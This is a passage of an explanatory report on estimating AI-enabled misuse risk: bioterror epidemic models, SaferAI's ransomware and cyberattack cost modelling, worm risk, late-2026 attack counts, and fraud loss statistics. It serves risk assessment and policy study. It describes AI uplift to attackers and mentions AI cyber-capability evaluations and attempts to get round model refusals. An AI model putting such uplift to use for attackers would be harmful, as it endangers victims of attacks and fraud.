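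Intent and the death toll also contribute most of the uncertainty. For STEM graduates, the top of each range is 100 times the bottom, compared with 40 times for laboratory success and four times for the number of people. More precise population figures would hardly narrow the range of the final estimate.

Estimates of uplift depend especially on the rate of attempts by people without a PhD. If that rate were one in a billion, as in the appendix, and still doubled with AI, the chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.12% to 0.28%. The estimate without AI would barely change, because most of that risk comes from people with PhDs, but AI would multiply the risk by little more than two instead of seven. An assessor could therefore be roughly right about today's risk but badly wrong about how much AI adds to it.

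In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. A risk threshold that specified only the probability of an epidemic would miss most of the increase in expected deaths.

The model can also give a rough estimate of how much safeguards would reduce the risk. Suppose they prevent 80% of the improvement in laboratory success in every group. The annual chance of an epidemic then falls from 1.13% to 0.38% if the prospect of higher success rates still tempts people to try, or to 0.26% if the safeguards also remove that temptation. Both figures are still above the original 0.15%, and neither accounts for attackers who would switch to another AI model.

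### What other forecasters think

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and supplied their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01–1%) to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) in the main AI scenario, and their median estimate of annual deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. GovAI's web page for Righetti's report gives 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, but the report gives 0.15% and 1.0%.

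The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks. They had read his draft, including his reasoning and estimates, before giving their own, and they could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. Their estimates also varied so much that some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap. One reviewer didn't expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected AI to have an even stronger effect than most people did.

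*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed a larger panel on a broader question. The panel included 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the panel estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how particular AI capabilities and safeguards would change that risk.

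The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Models already outscore individual virologists on tests of this kind, so that condition is closer to being met than when the experts made their estimates.

The proportional increase is fivefold in the survey, compared with sevenfold in Righetti's model. The two results don't confirm each other, because Righetti used the survey as evidence for several of his inputs. The questions also differ, since the survey covers any perpetrator and sets a higher minimum death toll.

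In a later study by the institute, Parry and colleagues surveyed the 77 forecasters who had predicted the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. Each forecaster estimated the chance that, in 2028, a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning that the trial had found no significant benefit from AI, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

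This is a small change, given how badly most of them had overestimated the novices. It may be reasonable, because a trial of novices provides little evidence about PhDs, states or laboratory accidents. Those who had predicted the trial most accurately gave lower estimates, with a median of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after.

The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%, roughly twice as high as before, if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Similarly, in Righetti's model, a fivefold rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success, with nothing else changed, raises the estimated chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.28%. In both cases the risk rises much less than the novices' success rate, because novices are only one source of the risk.

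After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written benchmarks have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions may be too low.

### States, groups and linked estimates

Righetti's estimate covers only lone attackers, and his definition excludes even Aum Shinrikyo. A critic might object that states and large organisations have more money, more staff and better laboratories. Righetti narrowed the scenario so that he could examine it in depth. He also expects AI to make the most difference to people who can't succeed today, whereas some better-equipped attackers may already be able to. He therefore regards his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at this level. That holds only if his estimate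 for lone attackers isn't too high, and it could be, because intent is uncertain.

The other structural objection is that some of the six quantities are linked. L and O both depend on the attacker's skill, so multiplying L by an average person's operational success would underestimate the risk. To account for this, Righetti estimates O only for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, using his judgement to adjust it upwards.

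Not all the reviewers were convinced. One warned that a good scientist may be terrible at operational security, and another found the two quantities too intertwined to estimate separately. Ability and intent may also be linked, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to achieve. Righetti allows for this by giving PhDs a higher rate of attempts and by doubling the rate for everyone else in the AI scenario, but the sizes of both adjustments are guesses.

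If forecasters hesitate to give any single step a high probability, multiplying their six guesses can also make the product too low. To guard against this, Righetti showed the reviewers what their inputs implied and then asked for a final estimate, which could differ. Several changed their answers, though the medians stayed close to the model's. This check can catch results that reviewers find implausible, but they have little experience for judging what is plausible when the event has never happened.

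## How is the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks estimated?

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so there are far more past cases for estimating cyber risk than for estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic. SaferAI, the French non-profit that scored developers' safety frameworks, has made one of the most detailed attempts to use these cases. Its December 2025 study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimates the annual cost of nine kinds of cyberattack with and without AI.

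### From scenarios to an annual cost

The first of the study's six steps is to choose scenarios. SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept combinations that had been common in the past, looked realistic, differed from one another and seemed likely to benefit from AI. It graded the attackers on a five-level scale from RAND.

| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments |
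| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft for extortion; stealing and selling login details |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
| Leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of a small utility; sabotage of a large utility |
| The most capable states | Espionage |

Next, SaferAI split each scenario into four factors:

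Annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is also a product, obtained by multiplying the chances that attackers complete each stage. SaferAI defined the stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. It kept only the stages where failure would ruin the attack. The estimate for each stage assumes that attackers completed the one before. If experts instead picture a typical attacker at every stage, the product will be too low, because attackers who reach the later stages tend to be more skilled.

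The third step is to set a baseline without AI, which SaferAI did using information from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. The fourth is to choose benchmarks to represent a model's ability. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

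In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the factors. They are typically asked how likely a certain attacker is to complete a certain stage using a model that can solve every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

Finally, a Bayesian network combines the answers. Its arrows run from the benchmark scores to the stages and other factors, and from those to the annual harm. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. Because each run uses one expert's answers, an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals that would disappear if the computer mixed different experts' answers in each run. Users can enter a higher benchmark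 score and see how the estimated harm changes.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) presents this method as one of two main approaches to modelling risks from AI. The other uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds, as in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

### Ransomware against a small firm

SaferAI published the full working for one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

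Nobody keeps a list of such gangs, so SaferAI estimated their number. It started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and judged that 200 were gangs of the right size. It then estimated that 40% of gangs target firms of this size, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% get in through a software flaw. Multiplying 200 by these three shares gives about nine gangs, which SaferAI rounded to ten. The share that both steal and encrypt data is particularly uncertain, because the sources SaferAI consulted gave figures for related quantities from 30% to 96%. If that share were 93%, there would be about 22 gangs.

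The number of attempts is harder to estimate because gangs don't publish their failures. SaferAI calculated 150 attempts a year from the working time available, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a gang needs a payment to keep going, and chose 200. The 350 figure assumes that each gang member achieves three or four successes a year. However, one of the sources, on the ransomware group LockBit, implies about three successes a year per affiliate, and SaferAI counts a whole gang as one affiliate. If the whole gang achieves about three successes a year, the same calculation gives about 35 attempts.

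The table shows the best guesses, with 90% ranges in brackets. The AI columns come from a language model playing the part of experts.

| Quantity | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang a year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
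| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Encrypting the data | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 ($0.3–1.5 million) | $703,000 ($0.3–1.8 million) | $761,000 ($0.4–1.5 million) |

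Attackers without AI already succeed at least 85% of the time at each of four other stages, so SaferAI did not ask how AI would change them. The chance of succeeding at all four is about 59%. Multiplying the success rates for all the stages gives a baseline of 6.4%, or 128 successful attacks a year. Each successful attack costs about $0.8 million on average, made up of the recovery cost and a 30% chance of paying a $550,000 ransom, for a total of $102 million a year.

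SaferAI checked this estimate against what criminals are known to earn. The scenario implies about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all such gangs earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, which is fairly close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This gives some support for the product of the factors but not for each factor separately, since twice as many gangs making half as many attempts each would produce the same total.

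Multiplying the AI estimates in the same way, with the four unexamined stages unchanged, gives a success rate of 10.4% and annual harm of about $246 million. No estimate rises by more than 22% between the first two columns, yet total harm is 2.4 times as high. With AI that solves both benchmarks, annual harm is about $555 million.

The simulation's results are quite different. For the AI of late 2025, the most likely annual harm is $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.75 billion. The closeness of this figure to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the two were calculated differently. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided curve, which lies well below the curve's average because some runs produce enormous losses. The figure of $246 million comes from the same calculation as the baseline,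 but it is only a rough guide, since SaferAI warns that combining best guesses is statistically unsound. For AI that solves both benchmarks, the simulated peak is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

### Human experts and simulated ones

Human experts rated only the ransomware scenario. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revise them after a discussion. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, puts the cost of one scenario at $10,000 and the time required at eight weeks.

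The nine experts disagreed much more about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, and their disagreement about those three quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Their average for the total increase in harm was above the middle half of the simulated results because a minority of very high values raised it substantially. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't taken the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest benchmark tasks.

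SaferAI also examined whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. Some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. They may still be right, but this is a reason not to treat a narrow range as a sign of knowledge.

For all nine scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for this approach because language models are cheap and fast enough to update thousands of estimates as threats change, and others can audit the process. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of the number of gangs, the number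 of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These estimates are multiplied together, so if all three were half as large, the total would be an eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated one.

No one can yet tell which group was more accurate, because SaferAI has not compared its models with records of real incidents. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same language model with different instructions.

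The simulated experts estimated that the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the most important factor in any of them.

Seven out of nine is a less impressive result than it looks, because SaferAI had excluded scenarios in which it expected AI to provide little help. The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large firms, are doubtful too. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. The study's curve for such quantities has an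 average of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers ranges from 1 to 60, with 10 the most likely, which gives an average of about 17. If an estimator thinks AI makes no difference but gives a range of 8 to 12, the average is 10, and the risk model shows AI reducing the number of attackers by 40%.

SaferAI's study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and invites criticism of them. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* compares them to the first probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, from 1975. The US regulator partly rejected that study in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from such faults. This precedent suggests that imperfect numbers can be useful, although attackers, unlike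 reactor parts, can change their behaviour in response to a published analysis.

A critic who commented on the summary would rather ask experts directly for the total damage. Multiplying fixed factors leaves out how profitable attacks attract more attackers and how heavy losses lead firms to improve their defences. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total doesn't show which stage to defend. It conceded that treating attack and defence as static was probably the biggest weakness, and said it hoped to use both approaches. Using both would be worthwhile, because a large gap between the direct estimate and the product of the factors would show that the risk model had left something out.

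### What the benchmarks and scenarios miss

The estimates are only as reliable as the link between a model's skill at hacking puzzles and its usefulness for committing crimes. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, although the largest estimated increase was in phishing. SaferAI linked the size of ransoms to Cybench because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography, but admitted that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

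A benchmark also has to contain tasks that models can't yet solve. The best scores SaferAI used in its October 2025 simulations were 55% on Cybench, where GPT-4o had scored 12.5% in May 2024, and 12.5% on BountyBench. Progress on similar tests since then suggests that SaferAI's figures are badly out of date. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. The Bank for International Settlements, in *A Mythos moment?* (2026), cites a success rate of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, which was released a few weeks after Mythos Preview.

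AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

SaferAI's estimates for AI that solves both benchmarks are therefore probably a better guide to the models of December 2026 than its estimates for the AI of late 2025. But two models that solve every task get the same estimate, even if only one of them can break into a hardened network unaided, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's simulation. SaferAI plans to add simulated networks and incident reports to its evidence. These would help distinguish between such models, though experts would have to make a new set of estimates for each addition.

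The choice of scenarios has a similar weakness. SaferAI favoured attacks that had been common and dropped those it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) describes an attacker with no knowledge of industrial control systems who used Claude and GPT models in early 2026 to compromise several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in Monterrey. The attacker may still have been an experienced hacker, and getting into a utility's network is several steps short of sabotage. ThreatDown also sells security products, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious. Still, the case suggests that attacks considered unrealistic can become realistic within months.

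Unprecedented scenarios are also difficult to add to the model. If no amateur has ever attempted an attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. An assessor would have to estimate the new number of attempts directly, with no past rate to start from.

### What the attack counts of late 2026 show

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

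Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The increase, from under seven a day to about 52, is far too large to be chance. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

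These reports are good evidence of a rise, but weaker evidence of how much of it is due to AI. The British description fits an increase in the number of attempts better than an increase in skill. The Japanese figure doesn't distinguish between the two, because it counts breaches that organisations discovered and reported. A nearly eightfold rise could come from about eight times as many attempts at the same success rate, or about four times as many at double the rate. Better detection, or a single flaw in software that hundreds of organisations use, could also account for part of it. Observers suspect AI in many of the Japanese cases, but even proof that attackers used AI wouldn't show how many breaches it caused. If investigators found that attackers had used AI in 500 of the 830 breaches, but half of those would have happened anyway, the uplift from AI would be 250 breaches.

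Estimating how many attacks would have happened without AI requires a baseline, which is becoming harder to observe as more criminals use AI. SaferAI relied mostly on data from before AI use was widespread, and such data quickly go out of date. Police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, and its affiliates' average payout fell from about $30,000 that year to about $5,000 in 2025. Nobody can observe how ransomware would have developed after that without AI. Suppose losses would have fallen from $100 million to $50 million, but AI kept them at $100 million. A chart of losses would show no change, although half the losses would be due to AI.

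An assessor could partly separate the effect of AI from that of better reporting by comparing how fast different kinds of attack have increased. If AI helps mainly with certain kinds, those should have risen faster than the rest, whereas better reporting should raise them all. The comparison would need incident reports that record how the attackers got in and what tools they used.

### When many victims are hit at once

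SaferAI's range of $9 million to $1.75 billion reflects uncertainty about the *average* annual harm. It doesn't show how much worse a bad year would be than a typical one, which depends on whether attacks succeed independently of one another.

In the baseline ransomware scenario, 128 attacks succeed in an average year. If the attacks are independent, between about 106 and 150 will succeed in most years, and losses will stay near $100 million. If instead all the victims rely on the same software, and the gangs find a serious flaw in it once every ten years, they succeed 1,280 times in that year and not at all in the other nine. The average is still 128 attacks a year, but the year with the flaw costs about $1 billion.

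The average cost of an attack may change too. The 1,280 firms would all need the same few specialists to restore their systems, so recovery would take longer. If this doubled the damage per attack, the average annual harm would also double, to about $205 million. An estimate based on the cost of isolated attacks would not include this increase.

The clearest real examples are computer worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine without the attacker's help. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, found only two since 2009 that destroyed or locked data and caused at least $1 billion in damage. They estimate that WannaCry cost $1–4 billion and NotPetya around $10 billion, and they infer a chance of about 13% a year for a worm on this scale. But both worms struck in 2017 and used tools leaked from the US National Security Agency, so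 they are almost a single event. Only one of the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 had such an attack, which suggests a rate closer to 6% a year.

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have done much more damage. A researcher activated an accidental off switch in WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion, from an insurance scenario, as a rough upper bound on the damage from such a worm. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios involves a worm like these, so adding up all nine would leave out what may be the costliest form of cyberattack on record.

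In one study, researchers judged that the bottleneck for a damaging worm attack is finding and exploiting the rare flaws that let a worm spread through widely used software. They asked small groups of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, 17 to 21 people in each round, to imagine that a freely downloadable model without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to find and exploit such flaws. Under that assumption, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. Each figure was at least three times the same group's estimate if AI made no further progress.

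Halstead and Righetti also estimated attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage separately, then multiplied the estimates to get an increase in expected harm of roughly $1–10 billion a year. This broadly agrees with the direct estimate, which partly answers the critic who expected breaking the problem into parts to mislead, although many of the same people supplied both estimates. The increase is between seven and 70 times the $144 million that late-2025 AI added to the small-firm ransomware scenario. The comparison is loose because the worm estimate depends on a capability that may not yet be freely available. The median expert expected models to reach that capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Mythos.

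Sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is only weak evidence about annual risk. Even if the risk of a major worm were 41% a year, there would be a 77% chance of six months without one. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, unlike the model in the survey.

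An annual average can also hide a dangerous period just after a model's release. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to speed up finding flaws and writing fixes more than it speeds up installing those fixes. They think it plausible that 90% of users of common software install a fix within two weeks to three months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns of systemic risk if fixes can't keep up with the discovery of flaws. If the risk is five times its usual level for three months and half its usual level for the next nine, the average for the year is only about 1.6 times the usual level. But a developer choosing between releasing a model immediately and giving defenders a head start needs to know the risk in the first three months.

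An annual average describes attacks on infrastructure even less well, because the attackers may not want to cause damage this year. In SaferAI's scenarios for utilities, they hide in the control systems so that they can cause a blackout during a future international crisis. A successful intrusion then costs almost nothing until the crisis, when every hidden intruder may act at once. Suppose attackers have access to 20 utilities, each blackout would cost $500 million, and the chance of a crisis is 2% a year. The expected loss is $200 million a year, but the country would lose nothing for decades and then $10 billion in a week. The loss could be larger, because neighbouring utilities that would normally lend power and repair crews would be without electricity too.

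Dollars are also a poor measure of that loss. SaferAI converts all harm into money for simplicity, but acknowledges that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. The same sum hurts some victims more than others. CSIS's *Who Pays?* argues that the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks may fall on small and foreign firms, which have less to spend on security. The average cost of $815,000 in the ransomware scenario would be minor for a large company, but it is about 8% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million, and could force that firm to close.

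## How is the risk of AI-assisted fraud estimated?

Most of the measurable harm from fraud is financial, and victims report it in huge numbers, so assessors have far more data to work with than they do for epidemics or blackouts. It is less clear whether this harm belongs in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Can fraud be catastrophic?

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, but those losses came from a million complaints, and California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. The line between one incident and many isn't always clear, though. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), cryptocurrency investment scams alone cost victims $7.2 billion, and organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficking victims as forced labour. At the scams' average loss of about $117,000, one group would need some 8,500 victims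 to take $1 billion.

A few very large thefts could do similar damage. According to Deloitte, an employee in Hong Kong sent criminals $25 million in January 2024 after a video call with deepfakes, or AI-generated imitations, of her chief financial officer and other colleagues. It would take 40 thefts of that size to reach $1 billion. Single thefts can exceed that sum. The FBI held North Korea responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, though by hacking.

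Fraud could also make people stop believing that a voice, a face or a payment request is genuine. This loss of trust is hard to measure. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that Barclays found 78% of British adults think AI has made scams more convincing, and only one in three feel confident of spotting an AI-generated scam. These are opinions, and people who hold them may still pay by card as before. A collapse of trust in payments would be rare, so an assessor would have to estimate the risk with scenarios and expert judgement.

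The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) separates crime from catastrophic risks, and describes the catastrophic ones as widespread and difficult to reverse. It recommends containing frequent harms quickly and setting capability thresholds in advance for irreversible ones. Meta has nevertheless set a threshold for fraud. Its 2025 framework, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reproduces, covers "widespread economic damage" from long-running scams, but Meta gives no figure for the damage. A model could cross the threshold by automating such scams from start to finish for much less than criminals now pay for the service.

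The British government moved serious and organised crime out of its register of acute risks because it treats such crime as a chronic risk, which had little to do with the size of the losses. The Cabinet Office separates acute from chronic risks largely by the response they need. An acute risk may need an emergency response, while a chronic one, such as widespread card fraud, needs changes in policy, strategy or day-to-day operations. The classified assessment behind the register had also stopped covering chronic risks in 2022, and the public version followed. The division is reasonable for everyday fraud, but it leaves no obvious place for a sudden mass theft or a collapse of trust.

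### From complaints to an AI share

An estimate from records needs four quantities:

AI-assisted losses = (reported cases × average loss ÷ share of losses reported) × share involving AI

The first two are easy to find. The Paypers' *UK Finance* gives the latest British figures, which come from the banking industry body UK Finance, not the government.

| Record | Losses | Cases | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
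| FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 1.01 million | Internet crime that victims report, including extortion and hacking |
| UK Finance, first half of 2026, authorised | £316 million | 138,345 | Payments that victims made themselves after a criminal deceived them |
| UK Finance, first half of 2026, unauthorised | £343.5 million | 1.64 million | Payments that criminals made, for example with stolen card details |

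Authorised losses rose by 22% in a year and unauthorised losses fell by 2%. The American and British totals aren't comparable. The average complaint to the FBI involves about $20,700, and the average authorised case in Britain about £2,300. One likely reason is that people ask their bank to refund a small loss but don't report it to the FBI.

British banks also record the unauthorised fraud they stop, which came to £810.5 million in the first half of 2026. Criminals therefore stole about 30% of the money they tried to take through unauthorised fraud. This share is a direct measure of vulnerability, which assessors of ransomware lack.

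Case counts can be a poor guide to losses. The averages in The Independent's *Investment scams pushing up amount of money being lost to APP fraud* (2025) imply that investment scams made up about 6% of authorised fraud cases in the first half of 2025 but 38% of the losses. If AI increased these scams by 10%, total cases would rise by 0.6% and losses by almost 4%.

Under-reporting is much harder to measure. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives a figure about seven times the FBI's. If that figure is right, online fraud costs Americans more each year than the $100 billion that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The losses reported to the FBI are about a fifth of that threshold.

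The FBI first published figures on AI for 2025, when it recorded 22,364 AI-linked complaints (2.2% of all complaints) and $893 million in AI-linked losses (4.3% of all losses). It counts a complaint as AI-linked if the information in it refers to AI. This misses victims who don't realise that a chatbot wrote the messages, and may well include victims who put money into a fake AI company, even if the criminals never used AI. The overcounting could be substantial, because investment scams account for 71% of the AI-linked losses.

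Suppose victims recognise a share *d* of the losses in which criminals used AI, and wrongly attribute to AI a share *f* of the rest. The observed share is then:

observed share = true share × *d* + (1 − true share) × *f*

The table solves this for the true share, using the FBI's 4.3% as the observed share.

| AI-assisted losses that victims recognise | True AI share if *f* is zero | True AI share if *f* is 2% |
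|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.3% ($0.9 billion) | 2.3% ($0.5 billion) |
| 50% | 8.6% ($1.8 billion) | 4.7% ($1.0 billion) |
| 20% | 21% ($4.5 billion) | 13% ($2.6 billion) |
| 10% | 43% ($8.9 billion) | 28% ($5.9 billion) |

Nobody knows which row is correct, and the answer probably differs from crime to crime. Victims linked 7% of losses from investment scams to AI, but only 1% of losses from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. Criminals may use AI less for business email compromise, or an accountant reading a well-written email may have no way to tell whether AI wrote it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved.

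Under-reporting widens the range further. If fraud losses actually total $150 billion and victims recognise a tenth of AI-assisted losses, AI played a part in $64 billion of fraud, about 70 times the FBI's figure. The uplift would be smaller, since some of those victims would have lost their money to criminals who didn't use AI. Changes in recognition will also make the trend hard to interpret. If victims recognised 20% of AI-assisted losses next year instead of 10%, the FBI's figure would double even if criminals did nothing differently.

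### What the $40 billion forecast rests on

Deloitte's Center for Financial Services produced a widely quoted forecast that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The forecast must cover fraud of every kind, because its 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime that year. People often mistake the $40 billion for losses caused by AI.

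To make its forecast, Deloitte scored each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud for exposure to generative AI. It then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of how widely criminals adopt the technology. It based the scores and rates on past trends and the opinions of its own fraud specialists. It used no measurements of criminals' use of AI, and hardly any existed in 2024. The arithmetic is also slightly wrong, because the stated growth rate of 32% a year gives $37 billion, not the forecast total.

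The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Growth of 32% a year implies losses of $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. This is weak evidence about AI's effect on fraud, because someone who ignored AI could have made the same prediction by assuming that growth would slow a little. Reported losses grew by 44% a year between 2020 and 2023, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022. To reach $40 billion, losses would now have to grow by 38% a year, compared with 26% in 2025.

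The forecast for business email compromise has been less accurate so far. Deloitte expected AI to be especially useful for this crime and, in its aggressive scenario, forecast losses of $11.5 billion by 2027. Losses were $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so they would have to nearly double in each of the next two years to reach that figure.

To isolate AI's contribution, a forecaster has to estimate how much losses would have grown without it. If losses would have grown by 20% a year anyway, they would reach $25.5 billion in 2027, and AI would account for $14.5 billion of the $40 billion. If they would have grown by 34% a year, AI would account for almost none of it. Deloitte later used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to forecast that losses from scams in which victims authorise the payment would grow from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. That is about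 16% a year, roughly half the rate in the earlier forecast, though it covers a narrower set of crimes.

British figures give the same reason for caution. UK Finance thinks AI has made it easier for criminals to get into fraud. Yet losses to authorised push payment scams peaked at £583.2 million in 2021, before current AI tools existed, and were £576.4 million in 2025, according to LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026).

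### A Bayesian network for phishing

Loss totals combine the effects of AI with everything else that changes from year to year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published by Berkeley researchers in January 2026, tries to separate AI's effects from the rest by modelling the causes. Its case study is phishing, in which criminals send messages that appear to come from somebody trustworthy.

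The researchers begin with a sample risk threshold. A model would cross it if its knowledge, tool use and ease of access changed attackers' methods so much that they outpaced defenders, or caused a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. The researchers would judge defenders by how easily they can block attacks and recover from them. They then split attackers' methods into six groups. One group is social engineering (manipulating people), which they split further into types such as phishing and deepfakes.

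The network's nodes, or variables, include the AI's command of language, the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, the quality of email filters and the speed at which defenders adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The researchers propose several kinds of evidence for setting the probabilities:

| Factor | Evidence about attackers | Evidence about defenders |
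|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Benchmarks, and attempts to get round refusals | Tests of filters and of detectors for AI-generated content |
| Personal targeting | Benchmarks and threat intelligence | Loss of accuracy on personalised messages; studies of staff training |
| Automation | Tests of planning and tool use; prices of criminal AI services | Time taken to contain an attack |
| Volume | Past counts of phishing; criminals' access to models | Models' refusal rates; cost of defences |

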